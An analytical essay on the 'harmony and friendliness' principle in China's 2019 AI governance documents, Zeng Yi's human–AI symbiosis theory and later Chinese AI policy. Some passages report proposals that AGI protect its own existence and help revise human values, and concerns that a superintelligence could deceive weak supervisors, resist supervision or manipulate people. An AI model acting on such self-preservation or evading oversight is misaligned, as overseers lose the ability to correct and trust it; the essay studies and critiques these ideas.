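# The Harmony and Friendliness Principle in China's 2019 AI Governance Principles

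## What the two 2019 documents say about harmony

"Harmony and friendliness" (和谐友好) is the first of eight AI governance principles that a Chinese government expert committee issued on 17 June 2019. Under this principle, AI development should serve the common well-being of humanity, conform to human values and promote harmony between people and machines. Three weeks earlier, a research institute in Beijing had published fifteen principles, one of them titled "Harmony and Cooperation". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences helped draft both texts and later built a theory of human–AI coexistence on the idea of harmony. The two 2019 texts use the word differently, however, and neither defines it.

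### Who issued them, and with what force

The national text goes back to 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published a development plan for a "new generation" of AI. The plan aimed for world leadership in AI and, according to *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), set an interim goal of new laws and ethical norms for AI by 2025. The office in charge of carrying out the plan created the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee to study legal, ethical and social questions, according to the official preface to the committee's Chinese text, 新一代人工智能治理原则 (2019). The introduction to New America's *Translation* (2019) says the Ministry of Science and Technology, which led the plan, founded the committee in March 2019. Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives the date as February.

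Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, chaired the seven-member committee. Four other members, including Zeng, came from universities and the Academy of Sciences, and the remaining two came from the online retailer JD.com and the AI firm Megvii. The committee's main task for the year was to draft the principles (the Governance Principles from here on). Its members collected suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and consulted outside parties. The investor and AI scientist Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to the first meeting. The preface mentions broad consensus but doesn't list which suggestions the committee accepted or rejected, so explanations of particular word choices are mostly guesswork.

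The earlier document, the Beijing AI Principles, came from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Packt Hub notes that the same ministry and the Beijing city government back BAAI. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) lists BAAI's co-publishers as Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Zeng was the lead drafter. The principles came out on Saturday 25 May 2019, though New America and a journal reprint, *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), both give 28 May.

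Neither document is a law. The Governance Principles use "should" (应) throughout, contain no penalties and name no enforcing body. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* describes both Chinese texts as legally unenforceable, like AI ethics guidelines elsewhere. *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, records the national text as enacted by the central government but summarises its contents as "aspirational".

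In official media, experts whom Zhang (2019) interviewed for the China Daily article *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* saw the principles as a framework for scientists and lawmakers, and Liu's television report of June 2019 presented them as the basis for future legislation. But the measures that followed in the first year were voluntary. Xue told Dou (2020), in *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*, that more AI companies had published internal policies based on the principles, but complained that firms still collected too much user data. Xue was assessing the work of the committee he chaired, and he gave no figures.

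### The first principle, clause by clause

In Chinese, the principle is a single sentence in three parts, all with the grammatical subject "AI development" (人工智能发展). The duties so described fall on the people and organisations that develop AI, and the principle does not require machines themselves to behave harmoniously.

The opening part sets the goal of increasing the common well-being of humanity (人类共同福祉). The word "common" means that AI that enriches only one company or country would not be enough.

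The middle part states that AI development should conform to human values and ethics, promote human-machine harmony (人机和谐), and serve the progress of human civilisation. The first requirement is the closest the text comes to what researchers now call alignment, or making AI systems act on human intentions and values. The glossary of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, defines alignment similarly and adds that current work tends to focus on behaviour. The Governance Principles are much looser and do not specify whose values count or how a developer would check that a system conforms to them.

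The last part makes safeguarding the security of society and respecting 人类权益, roughly the rights and interests of humankind, preconditions for AI development. Developers should avoid misuse, and the text prohibits abuse and malicious use outright. The wording on misuse is presumably weaker because people can misuse a system by accident.

"Human-machine harmony" is a four-character phrase in a sentence mostly about human welfare and preventing harm. The committee did not explain it. It could mean that machines should be pleasant and safe to work with, that automation should not set workers against technology, or that people and AI should one day live side by side as distinct kinds of being. "Friendliness" (友好) is even vaguer because it appears in the heading but not in the sentence below it.

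On the day of release, Zeng told Liu that many companies were developing "human-centric approaches for AI", whereas China would like to promote harmony between humans and ecology. The remark does not clarify what harmony means in the first principle, which does not mention ecology. Ecology does appear in the preface of the Governance Principles and in the third principle, on inclusion and sharing.

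The fifth principle, "safe and controllable" (安全可控), deals with control. In it, the committee asked for steady improvement in the transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability of AI systems, so that people can gradually come to audit, supervise, trace and trust them. It also asked for robustness against interference and for the capacity to assess and manage safety. The eighth principle, on agile governance, adds continued research into the risks of more advanced future AI. These two principles are more informative than the first about the committee's views on keeping powerful systems in check. The preface does not rank the eight principles, so harmony's position at the top of the list is weak evidence that it overrides control.

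### Two English versions

Most foreign readers know the text through one of two translations. China Daily published *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on the day of release, with the committee's name as the byline. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy into English, produced the other, *Translation* (2019), which New America also carried. DigiChina's version is generally closer to the Chinese.

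| Chinese | Literal sense | China Daily | DigiChina |
|---|---|---|---|
| 和谐友好 | harmony and friendliness | Harmony and Human-friendly | Harmony and friendliness |
| 共同福祉 | common well-being | well-being | common well-being |
| 人机和谐 | human-machine harmony | human-machine harmony | human-machine harmony |
| 社会安全 | security of society | social security | societal security |
| 人类权益 | rights and interests of humankind | human rights | human rights |

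Some of the differences change the meaning. "Human-friendly" specifies who should be friendly to whom, which the Chinese heading does not. "Social security" will make many English readers think of pensions. The China Daily version also replaces the graded treatment of misuse and abuse with a single instruction to prevent both "by all means". In the second principle, it qualifies the elimination of bias with "as much as possible", which is not in the Chinese.

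Both translations loosely render 人类权益 as "human rights". 权益 covers rights and interests together, and in the next principle both translate the 权益 of stakeholders as their "rights and interests". The usual Chinese term for human rights is 人权. UNESCO's 人工智能与教育北京共识 (2019), the outcome document of a conference on AI and education held in Beijing a month earlier, uses that term, for example, when it describes education as a basic human right. The Chinese text of the Foreign Ministry's 全球人工智能治理倡议, a 2023 initiative on global AI governance, repeats the 2019 precondition word for word, and the ministry's own English version, the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, translates the phrase as "the rights and interests of humanity".

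An English reader who cites the first principle as a commitment to human rights is relying on the translation. The Chinese wording is broader and less definite, because it covers interests as well as rights and assigns them to humankind (人类), which could mean each person or the species as a whole.

The published record does not show whether the committee chose 权益 over 人权 in 2019 deliberately or out of habit. The committee issued the English version, which uses "human rights", under its own name. In September 2021 it also issued a set of ethical norms, 《新一代人工智能伦理规范》, the first of which calls for respect for human rights (人权) alongside the fundamental interests of humankind. A settled objection to the term therefore seems unlikely, although the committee's views could have changed in those two years.

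### Harmony as cooperation between institutions

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* contain seven principles on research and development, three on use and five on governance. "Harmony and Cooperation", the twelfth of the fifteen, is a governance principle. It calls for cooperation across disciplines, sectors, organisations and regions to build a worldwide system of AI governance. This cooperation is meant to avoid a "malicious AI race", share experience of governing AI, and cope jointly with AI's effects in the spirit of "Optimizing Symbiosis".

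Under this principle, institutions and countries should cooperate with each other, and machines are not included. Zeng's comment to Xinhua at the release fits this reading, since he hoped for deeper cooperation among organisations, institutions and countries "to achieve harmony and optimal symbiosis". The phrase "Optimizing Symbiosis" could include machines, because the text does not name the partners in the symbiosis, and Zeng takes up this phrase in his later work. In May 2019, though, the principle was mainly a response to the danger that competition would override caution.

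The Governance Principles cover matters such as human values and controllability in one sentence, while the BAAI text spreads them over several principles. Its "For Humanity" principle, in the research and development group, requires AI to serve people and conform to their values and overall interests. It also requires sufficient respect for "privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights", a list more focused on the individual than anything in the first national principle. The "Control Risks" principle covers controllability, along with robustness, reliability and data security.

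The last of the fifteen principles, "Long-term Planning", encourages research on the risks of augmented intelligence (usually understood as AI that extends human abilities), artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches humans in all cognitive abilities, and superintelligence is AI that surpasses them in all. Definitions vary, and the Singapore glossary only requires AGI to match humans in most cognitive work. The national text names none of these three kinds of AI. The principle looked notably far ahead for a 2019 ethics code, and BAAI kept it separate from harmony.

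Some web pages confuse the two documents. The You On AI Field Guide's *The Beijing AI Principles*, for instance, gives BAAI and 25 May 2019 as the origin but lists the eight national principles as the contents. It also argues that BAAI made a philosophical claim by putting harmony first, but the first principle in BAAI's list is "Do Good". The quickest way to tell the documents apart is to count the principles, since BAAI's has fifteen and the national committee's has eight.

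### The classical idea behind the word

Commentators on both texts often cite the long history of harmony in Chinese thought. The central term is 和, the first character of the modern word 和谐. In Confucian writing, it means concord among things that stay different. In the best-known formula, 和而不同, from the *Analects* of Confucius, the cultivated person harmonises with others without becoming the same as them.

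Chenyang Li, in *Community without Harmony?*, illustrates the point with a story from an ancient chronicle. The duke of Qi boasted of how well he got on with his minister Ju, who agreed with him about everything. The philosopher Yanzi replied that this was sameness (同), not harmony. A good soup needs different ingredients, some with opposite flavours, and music needs different instruments. Li adds that the minister may well have agreed out of fear. For Li, harmony is an ongoing process in which the parties adjust to each other, and equity between them is a crucial condition. He distinguishes it sharply from domination, where one side controls the other by force or threat and the result only looks peaceful.

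A review of Li's *The Confucian Philosophy of Harmony* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a more everyday example. Two roommates want the living room at the same hours, one to work and the other to watch television. If one gives in or drives the other out, the conflict ends without harmony, but if they agree on a timetable, both can go on living as they wish. The reviewer accepts this example but doubts that any single value unites harmony in a person, a family, a nation and the cosmos. That doubt is relevant to the 2019 texts because an argument for harmony among people does not automatically apply to harmony between people and machines.

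Neither text cites Confucius, and the classical idea of harmony fits some passages better than others. It suits "Harmony and Cooperation", where countries with different systems are meant to work together. It also suits the seventh of the Governance Principles, which does not use the word harmony but calls for an international framework that fully respects each country's own principles and practices. Human-machine harmony is harder to fit, because harmony in Li's sense would need two parties, each with its own standpoint and some claim to fair treatment. If AI systems are tools, they have no standpoint, and keeping them controllable, as the fifth principle requires, dominates nobody. The fifth principle would begin to conflict with a classical reading of the first if AI systems ever became more than tools.

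## Zeng Yi's case for human–AI symbiosis

Zeng expects AI systems to become more than tools. Since 2018 he has argued that people should prepare for this by writing principles for both humans and AI. He describes harmony as a relationship between two kinds of living being, which goes further than either 2019 text.

### From human-centred to harmonious design

*Ethical Principles, Norms and Specifications*, a catalogue of work by Zeng's research centre, lists him as the sole author of the 2018 Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles. Heath (2020), in *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, a summary of a book chapter by the technology researcher Danit Gal, describes the principles' aim as harmony through mutual respect, empathy and altruism. Their ideas included that AI should have privacy and that humans should not show bias against machines. Zeng returns to both of these duties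 to machines in his later work.

In the same year, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compared 27 sets of AI principles by searching them for keywords on ten topics. The harmonious principles touched on eight of the ten, though without much detail. The paper recommends that universities and companies take safety more seriously, that people who write principles plan for AGI and superintelligence, and that design move from "human-centered" to "harmonious". Design should make this move, the paper argues, because human society is itself changing, so principles should treat both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems".

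Zeng and colleagues don't argue in the paper that future AI will be alive. They compare several texts, including a report from the engineers' association IEEE, which wants AI always to remain subordinate to human judgment and control, and a text from IBM, which holds that AI systems will not realistically become conscious. They treat these views as ones to combine with their own, but if IBM is right, much of the reason for harmonious design disappears.

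In an essay for the British innovation foundation Nesta, Gal reports Zeng's explanation of the phrase "Optimizing Symbiosis" in the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. Zeng relates it to harmony in Chinese philosophy, where all forms of life evolve in harmony and do not compete. Gal adds that it is especially relevant to humans and machines. Zeng, the lead drafter, therefore probably had machines in mind, although his co-publishers may have read the phrase differently.

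### Tools, partners or enemies

In a November 2020 talk, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Zeng placed schools of AI ethics between two poles, "human centric" and "ecology/cosmos centric". The schools included Stanford's human-centred AI, Berkeley's human-compatible AI and the European Union's trustworthy AI. He put the Beijing AI Principles under "AI for Sustainable Development" and gave "Harmonious AI" a separate label, which suggests that even he did not regard the Beijing text as a full statement of his view.

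In the talk, Zeng also distinguished three views of AI, as a tool, as a partner, and as a competitor or enemy. He attributed the last to most Western countries. His slides give no evidence for this, and the IEEE and IBM texts in his 2018 comparison treat AI as a tool. In *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, the chapter that Heath summarises, Gal (2019) uses a simpler scale from tool to partner. She finds that Chinese policy is moving towards the tool end, while local practice and culture include experiments with partnership.

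Zeng traces harmony to Confucian thought of about 500 BCE and extends it from the self, the family and government to relations between countries, and then to relations between humans and AI. He adds the Japanese idea of *wa* and the African philosophy of *ubuntu*, summed up as "I am because we are". Zeng (2021) wrote that this shared understanding could inspire harmonious coexistence with AI. The traditions differ, however. In his slides, Zeng describes *wa* as "peaceful unity and conformity", and a few lines later he urges the audience to be in harmony yet different. Conformity is close to what Yanzi, in the story of the soup, dismissed as sameness. All three traditions also developed around relations among people, so extending them to machines is Zeng's own step and needs a separate argument.

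Zeng bases part of that argument on a Chinese food delivery case in the talk. Planning software pressed riders to go ever faster or lose money, until some broke traffic rules and risked their lives. Zeng said this happened because the software does not understand what speeding up means for a rider, or what it means to kill someone, and he wants machines that do. A delivery company could also simply have set longer deadlines, and the line he quotes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, about being sure of the purpose we put into a machine, fits that remedy at least as well as his.

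### Nine forms of life and three sets of duties

*Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (Zeng, Lu and Sun, 2023) gives the fullest list of duties. It describes a future "sustainable symbiotic society" with at least nine forms of life. Humans, non-human animals and plants already exist. Four more would develop from humans or be modelled on human intelligence: people with augmented intelligence (through brain–computer interfaces, for example), digital humans copied or uploaded from natural ones, AGI, and superintelligence. The other two are artificial animals and artificial plants. The paper excludes today's AI, which it classes as "machine intelligence", a lifeless tool that serves the living members.

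Zeng and his coauthors make two arguments about harmony between humans and more intelligent beings. The first is that if people cannot live in harmony with the species they now dominate, new forms of intelligent life become less likely to live in harmony with people. The second is that superintelligence will surpass humans in every cognitive function, and so probably in empathy and altruism too. The second argument is weak because skill at reading someone's feelings is different from caring about them. Zeng's later work accepts that an AI could use such skill to deceive.

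AGI and superintelligence receive eleven duties. They should match or surpass humans in empathy and altruism, and they must not harm humans or stand by while they come to harm. Under "Existence Protection", they need to protect their own existence, as long as this does not endanger humans or other intelligent beings. The exception is when an AI breaks the law and a legal decision is made not to keep it alive.

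Humans have six duties. They include not threatening the survival of AGI and superintelligence as groups for humanity's own benefit, unless these pose an extreme risk to human existence. Humans should also respect the privacy of AI as long as it poses no actual challenge to human safety, and, as creators, they should check and verify the beings they build. The duties to inspect and to respect privacy conflict, because people would find out whether an AI is dangerous by inspecting it. The paper's partial answer is that an AI must explain itself where its privacy concerns humans, but this only helps if the explanation is honest.

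The remaining five duties bind both sides. Humans and AI should write the laws and norms of the new society together and reconcile conflicts of interest through empathy and altruism. The more intelligent party should find ways of communicating that suit the less intelligent one. Humans still keep a privileged position, because the text makes its main protections for AI subject to human safety.

### The steps of super co-alignment

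In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) consider how to build an AI that would honour those duties. They start from the problem OpenAI calls "superalignment", which is how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intentions.

Zeng and colleagues argue that existing methods would fail because they pass values in only one direction, from humans to AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model is trained to produce outputs that people rate highly, but people cannot reliably rate work that is beyond them. Another method uses a weaker AI to supervise a stronger one. In one experiment, researchers supervised GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level model and recovered much of GPT-4's capability. Zeng and colleagues reply that a strong model could learn to deceive a weak supervisor, and that a superintelligence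 might resist supervision or have no motive to remain a learner. Methods in which AI systems give feedback or debate each other still depend on guidelines that humans set, so the system may comply without recognising the values as its own. Human values also differ between cultures and change over time.

The authors conclude that humans and AI must shape the values of the future society together. This goes beyond their premises. If humans cannot tell whether a superintelligence is deceiving them, they also cannot tell whether it is sincere when it proposes a new value. Because human values change, an AI needs to keep up with them, but it can do so without having a say in what they become. The case for giving AI a say depends on the earlier claim that AGI and superintelligence will be living beings with interests of their own.

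The proposal has an external and an internal part. The external part is oversight, in which humans make the final decisions. Automated tools search for cases where a system departs from human values, trace the cause and help correct it. Developers adjust several layers of safeguards as the AI develops.

Inner alignment is supposed to give the AI its own reasons to behave well. Developers would first give it a sense of self, which includes perceiving its own body, accumulating experience and recognising how its actions affect others. They would then build on this to add theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and want, followed by affective empathy, the ability to share what others feel. Zeng and his co-authors expect moral intuition and moral reasoning to grow from these abilities. They model this process on the evolution of morality in mammals, which they trace from care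 for offspring to care for mates, kin and larger groups. They compare present AI to a child whose character adults can still form, and want developers to do this work while AI remains controllable.

In their view, neither oversight nor inner alignment is enough alone. An AI with a strong theory of mind understands people better but can also manipulate them better, so oversight has to continue. But without inner alignment, oversight may produce only surface obedience.

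In the last step, humans, AGI and superintelligence revise their values jointly. In the slides of a later talk, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng calls changing humans the harder half of the task because human minds evolve slowly. The 2025 paper states that there is "no guarantee" of harmony and says only that successful co-alignment would give a superintelligence good reasons for it.

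### Wang Yangming and the claim that AI does not think

Zeng doubts that training on human ratings can produce morality at all, and he draws on Wang Yangming (1472–1529), a Confucian philosopher of the Ming dynasty, to explain why. Wang's "four-sentence teaching" begins with the claim that the mind in substance has neither good nor evil. Good and evil appear when intentions form, people tell them apart by conscience, and the last step is to do good and remove evil.

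Zeng and colleagues apply this to AI. Before training, a system has neither good nor evil, and training on human data brings in both. Developers then use human feedback to try to teach the system to know good from evil. Zeng and colleagues believe this cannot succeed, because knowing requires understanding, understanding requires thinking, and thinking requires a self. Zeng therefore contrasts passive "value alignment" with active "moral AI".

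The authors draw the link between thinking and a self from Descartes, saying that "I think, therefore I am" works in the first person but "you think, therefore you are" does not. They hold that current AI has no self and therefore does not think. This is a philosophical claim about selfhood, not a finding about capability. The paper opens by noting that language models have reached human and even superhuman levels on multiple benchmarks.

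The paper gives little independent argument that current systems lack a self. Its use of Descartes also makes that claim harder to support, because if an outsider cannot establish from a machine's apparent thinking that it has a self, the outsider is also poorly placed to rule one out. Zeng has nevertheless kept to the position. According to Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*, a report on his lecture and interview of 5 November 2025, he described current AI as able to process information but lacking substantive understanding.

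Under this claim, present systems still count as tools. Zeng, Lu and Sun define AGI by its cognitive abilities and then state that it has life. They treat machine intelligence as both lifeless and less intelligent than AGI. A system that matched humans in every cognitive ability but had no self would fit neither category, and it is unclear whether its privacy or existence would deserve protection.

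### Two experiments with small agents

Zeng and colleagues cite two studies from their own group as early evidence for inner alignment. The first, *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024), describes an agent built on a spiking neural network, whose artificial neurons fire in pulses as biological ones do. The agent learns to link its own emotions with their outward signs. When it perceives the same signs in another agent, its emotion neurons fire. Negative emotion suppresses simulated dopamine neurons, which gives the agent a motive to relieve the other's distress.

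The researchers tested the model in a two-agent rescue, in a multi-agent version of the snowdrift game (where each player would rather leave a shared task to the others) and in interactions between robots. The empathic agents consistently put helping first, even when it left them worse off, and those with higher empathy levels more readily paused their own tasks. However, the researchers set the empathy levels through groups of inhibitory neurons and drew on moral philosophy to build in a factor that prioritises altruism. The results therefore support the mechanism as a way of producing helpful behaviour, but don't show that altruism emerges from empathy without these design choices.

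Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, took their scenario from the story of Sima Guang, who as a boy smashed a water vat to save a drowning child. They made six small grid worlds in which an agent can move, wait or smash adjacent vats. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 at each step. It gets no points from the environment for saving anyone or for sparing a vat. An agent that enters a vat is stuck there for the rest of the episode, so it can learn from its own experience what being trapped is like.

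The agent also imagines many other goals, each with randomly assigned rewards, and estimates how well it could do at them. Qᵢ(s, a) is its estimate for imagined goal *i* if it takes action *a* in situation *s*, and Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the estimate if it does nothing. The difference, Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅), measures what the action opens up or closes off. The side-effect penalty is the average size of the losses over all imagined goals. For the empathy reward, the agent works out the same difference from the other person's position and averages gains and losses together. Smashing an occupied vat frees the person inside, so it scores well. The researchers then combine the three terms:

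total reward = (task reward − α × side-effect penalty + β × empathy reward) ÷ ((α + β)/2)

α and β set how much weight the agent gives to damage and to others. The results below are averages over the last 100 training episodes.

| World | Measure | Task reward only | Plus side-effect penalty | Plus empathy reward | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, nobody trapped | Vats left intact | 3.8% | 99.5% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
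| Basic, person trapped | Rescues | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Person off the direct route | Rescues | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| C-shaped, nobody trapped | Vats left intact | 49.9% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 66.6% |
| C-shaped, person trapped | Rescues | 0.3% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Rescue needing a detour | Rescues | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |

The agent with only the task reward rescued people in the basic world because the vat stood in its way. An agent that only avoids damage leaves people trapped, so safety should not be equated with caution. With both terms, the agent made a detour to rescue people. Under the full method, the agent destroyed about a third of the vats in the empty C-shaped world, although Tong and colleagues credit the method with avoiding side effects in all six worlds.

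"Autonomous" also overstates the result, because the researchers chose the empathy term, gave it a positive sign and set its weight. When they set both weights to 1, the penalty could be too small to stop the agent from smashing empty vats. They acknowledge that the environment is too simple and that their mechanism does not depend on the agent understanding human morality. Zeng argues more broadly that real alignment requires such understanding.

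These agents are very far from superintelligence. The grid is seven squares by five, the agent sees all of it, and the trapped person never moves. There is no overseer to deceive, so the experiment cannot test the danger described in the 2025 paper itself, that an AI could use its understanding of other minds to manipulate people. The experiment shows that designers can get an agent to rescue someone in simple cases by writing concern for that person's options into its reward. It does not show whether such concern would survive in a system able to rewrite its own goals.

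### Human control and shared values

The 2025 paper is least consistent about who has final authority. Zeng and colleagues see "no reasonable logic" in expecting superintelligence to stay with conventional human values, but a few sentences later they envision one that remains "fundamentally human-centric" and follows human intentions. They also leave the ultimate decision to humans, after arguing that humans will be unable to supervise a superintelligence effectively.

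The proposal can be read as a sequence. Humans keep firm control while they can and use that time to give AI a good character. Later, the AI helps to revise human values by dropping what the authors call human "biases and selfishness" while keeping the concern for people. This reading also explains why co-alignment applies only from AGI onward, since the authors think lesser systems could not take part in designing values. But it makes the proposal depend mostly on inner alignment, for which the evidence is weakest. It also leaves open what happens if humans consider a value essential and the superintelligence considers it a bias. Humans will have given up the final decision unless they can refuse the change, in which case the AI is only an adviser.

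Zeng still insists on human control of AI. His slides on safety red lines rule out giving up "meaningful and sufficient human control", and in the November 2025 lecture he said AI should be kept within prescribed boundaries, as a tool that benefits humanity and ecology. There, according to Yenching Academy, he also compared humans facing a super AI to ants facing humans, and asked whether people who fear such an AI had ever thought of protecting ants. He again said AI could become a tool, a partner or an adversary, depending above all on how people choose to build it today. Neither the 2023 principles nor the 2025 paper names a test, or a body, for deciding when a system has stopped being a tool.

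## What the principle means in Chinese governance

Zeng was one of seven members of the committee that issued the Governance Principles, but his theory of symbiosis is not official policy. Other commentators have read "harmony and friendliness" as Confucian moral guidance, as the Communist Party's language of social order, or as a Chinese label for principles found everywhere. Readers can also check these interpretations against the official texts since 2019, which show which parts of the wording officials kept and which they turned into rules.

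### A Confucian ethic of guidance

Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, compare the Governance Principles with seven requirements for trustworthy AI from an expert group set up by the European Commission. In their account, Confucian politics favours rule for the people by capable and virtuous leaders over rule by the people. They describe harmony as a balance people reach by restraining extreme passions, so that conflicts do not arise. In their view, principles written in this spirit direct developers towards the good of society and leave "little room for constraining rules". The European requirements start from the individual and aim to prevent known harms, which Fung and Etienne trace to the Enlightenment and to Europe's memory of totalitarianism.

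Part of their evidence is the wording. They contrast a European "must" on fairness with a Chinese text that would eliminate prejudice "as much as possible", but that qualification appears only in the committee's English version. Their other example, that transparency should "continuously improve", does match the Chinese original. The harmony principle itself also bans abuse and malicious use of AI outright, which is hard to reconcile with a value that only guides. The European requirements were voluntary guidelines too, so their "must" had no more legal force than the Chinese "should".

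A table in the paper places the first principle beside the EU's "societal and environmental well-being". The two overlap on well-being, but Fung and Etienne don't argue that they match, and several other rows pair principles that don't correspond at all, such as "open collaboration" and "accountability". The table is better read as two lists side by side than as a finding about what harmony means.

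Their claim about whom the principles protect is better supported. The European text names groups at risk of discrimination because of gender, ethnicity or disability, while the Chinese text refers to industries, regions and vulnerable groups in general. This difference narrowed in 2023, when China's Global AI Governance Initiative opposed bias based on ethnicity, belief, nationality and gender.

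Confucian heritage may not be the best explanation even where the contrast holds. Fung and Etienne note that Japan, with a similar heritage, has relatively low trust in its government, which they connect with the Fukushima nuclear accident. Their idea of harmony as restraint is also narrower than the one in Yanzi's story of the soup, which criticizes a minister for never disagreeing.

They expected China to avoid broad regulation until AI was in wide use and had done serious damage in particular areas. This prediction has held up fairly well, since the binding rules described below came years later and mostly address specific harms. They also wrote that the Chinese approach leaves out what AI might become, although the eighth of the Governance Principles covers this.

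### Harmony as political language

For Chinese readers in 2019, "harmony" was also a familiar political word. Hu Jintao, who led the Party from 2002 to 2012, made a "socialist harmonious society" (社会主义和谐社会) one of his main goals in response to growing inequality and unrest. The slogan combined promises of welfare and fairness with an emphasis on public order. Internet users soon joked that posts deleted by censors "had been harmonised" (被和谐), and some wrote "river crab" (河蟹), which sounds almost the same as 和谐, to get the joke past the filters. The Party still lists harmony among its twelve "core socialist values".

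*Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, argues that human-machine harmony "may indicate" an intention to prepare society for more data-driven monitoring and governance. The argument depends on reading the phrase together with the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which called for stronger "public opinion guidance" and proposed using AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes". MERICS also takes "societal security", in the last part of the first principle, to mean stability as the Party defines it, with collective well-being ahead of individual freedom.

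MERICS describes the use of AI for mass surveillance and the ethnic profiling of Uyghurs. It also describes data rules that restrict companies but leave the state almost free to collect what it wants. Megvii, a facial recognition firm with an executive on the drafting committee, had its own AI ethics committee, but one of the foreign members it listed said he had never joined. Officials had a reason to want a more accepting public, since over 70% of respondents in a 2019 survey worried about privacy violations from facial recognition. A visitor to a Hangzhou wildlife park sued over its face scans and won.

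None of this shows what the committee meant by human-machine harmony. MERICS connects two documents written two years apart by different authors, and cites no drafter or official who used the phrase this way. It also mentions a more obvious precedent in the 2017 plan, a call for an ethical framework for collaboration between people and machines. The "may" in the report's wording is therefore important, because the claim about monitoring is an inference from context. It is weaker than the claim about "societal security", a term with a long official history.

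MERICS's own account of the people involved also counts against a purely political reading. It says that genuine concern for AI ethics coexists with state surveillance, and that it would be wrong to see all academic work in the field as serving the state. It presents Zeng as a scholar who drew on Chinese philosophy for his harmonious principles, which he wrote a year before the national text. A sincere drafter and a government with other purposes could both have accepted the same four-character phrase.

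Political control is plainly part of Chinese AI ethics, but when officials later wanted to regulate AI's influence on public opinion, they did so openly, without relying on the word "harmony". According to a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a 2025 draft on ethics reviews would have reviewers confirm, among other things, that a technology does not undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". The final rules of April 2026 require extra expert review for systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social consciousness, according to the industry ministry's explanation.

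### What counting principles can show

Most of the first principle is standard in AI ethics codes, which commonly cover human well-being, human values, security and the prevention of misuse. Zeng, whose collection of codes grew from 27 in 2018 to 76 by October 2020, said in 2024 that 95% of the topics agree. Fung and Etienne cite two similar surveys by other researchers. One found 11 clusters of principles in 84 documents, and the other found eight themes in 36.

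Such counts can't show whether harmony adds something, because the keyword list for the 2018 comparison had no entry for harmony or symbiosis. A code that included human-machine harmony along with the usual topics would have scored the same as one that left it out. Even for Zeng's own harmonious principles, the comparison measured only their agreement with other codes, not the idea he considered new.

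Counting also treats two texts as agreeing when they use the same word for different things. Privacy is Fung and Etienne's best example. Both the Chinese and the European principles protect it, but Fung and Etienne argue that the Chinese principle restrains companies and malicious actors while the state keeps full access to personal data. The 95% figure is good evidence that drafters everywhere worry about the same subjects, but much weaker evidence that they agree on what to do about them.

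### The wording after 2019

If human-machine harmony is a working idea in Chinese policy, later texts should repeat it and give it some content. The same committee issued ethical norms in 2021, available in English in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). The 2023 initiative took the principles abroad. In April 2026, ten government departments issued trial measures on ethics review, which Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates unofficially. Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in July, and on 30 November 2026 Xinhua reported on new ethics guidelines for robot research.

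| Text | Harmony | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| Governance Principles, 2019 | Promote human-machine harmony (人机和谐) | Steadily improve controllability |
| Ethical norms, 2021 | Promote human-machine harmony and friendliness (人机和谐友好) | AI always under human control |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Absent | AI always under human control |
| Ethics review measures, April 2026 | One word in the statement of purpose | Users can control, guide and intervene |
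| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Absent | AI always under human control; prevent its loss |
| Robot research guidelines, November 2026 | Not among the five principles | People keep final control and can stop the system |

The phrase was most prominent in the 2021 norms. In 2019 "friendliness" had appeared only in the heading, but the Chinese text of the norms applied it to the relation between people and machines. The norms did not explain the combination of harmony and friendliness any better. Kaushik (2021) rendered it as harmony and friendship between man and machine in *AI Ethics*, a commentary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and added "Whatever that means". AGORA's English version, *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), omits friendliness.

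Harmony also no longer came first. It became one item in a paragraph on human welfare that opened with "people-centred" (以人为本), the official phrase for giving priority to human interests. Control, by contrast, had its own paragraph, which gave people the right to refuse an AI service, withdraw from an interaction and shut a system down at any time. The norms then listed 18 specific requirements for managers, developers, suppliers and users. Several helped people keep control, for example by asking suppliers to prepare for emergency intervention, but none mentioned harmony between people and machines.

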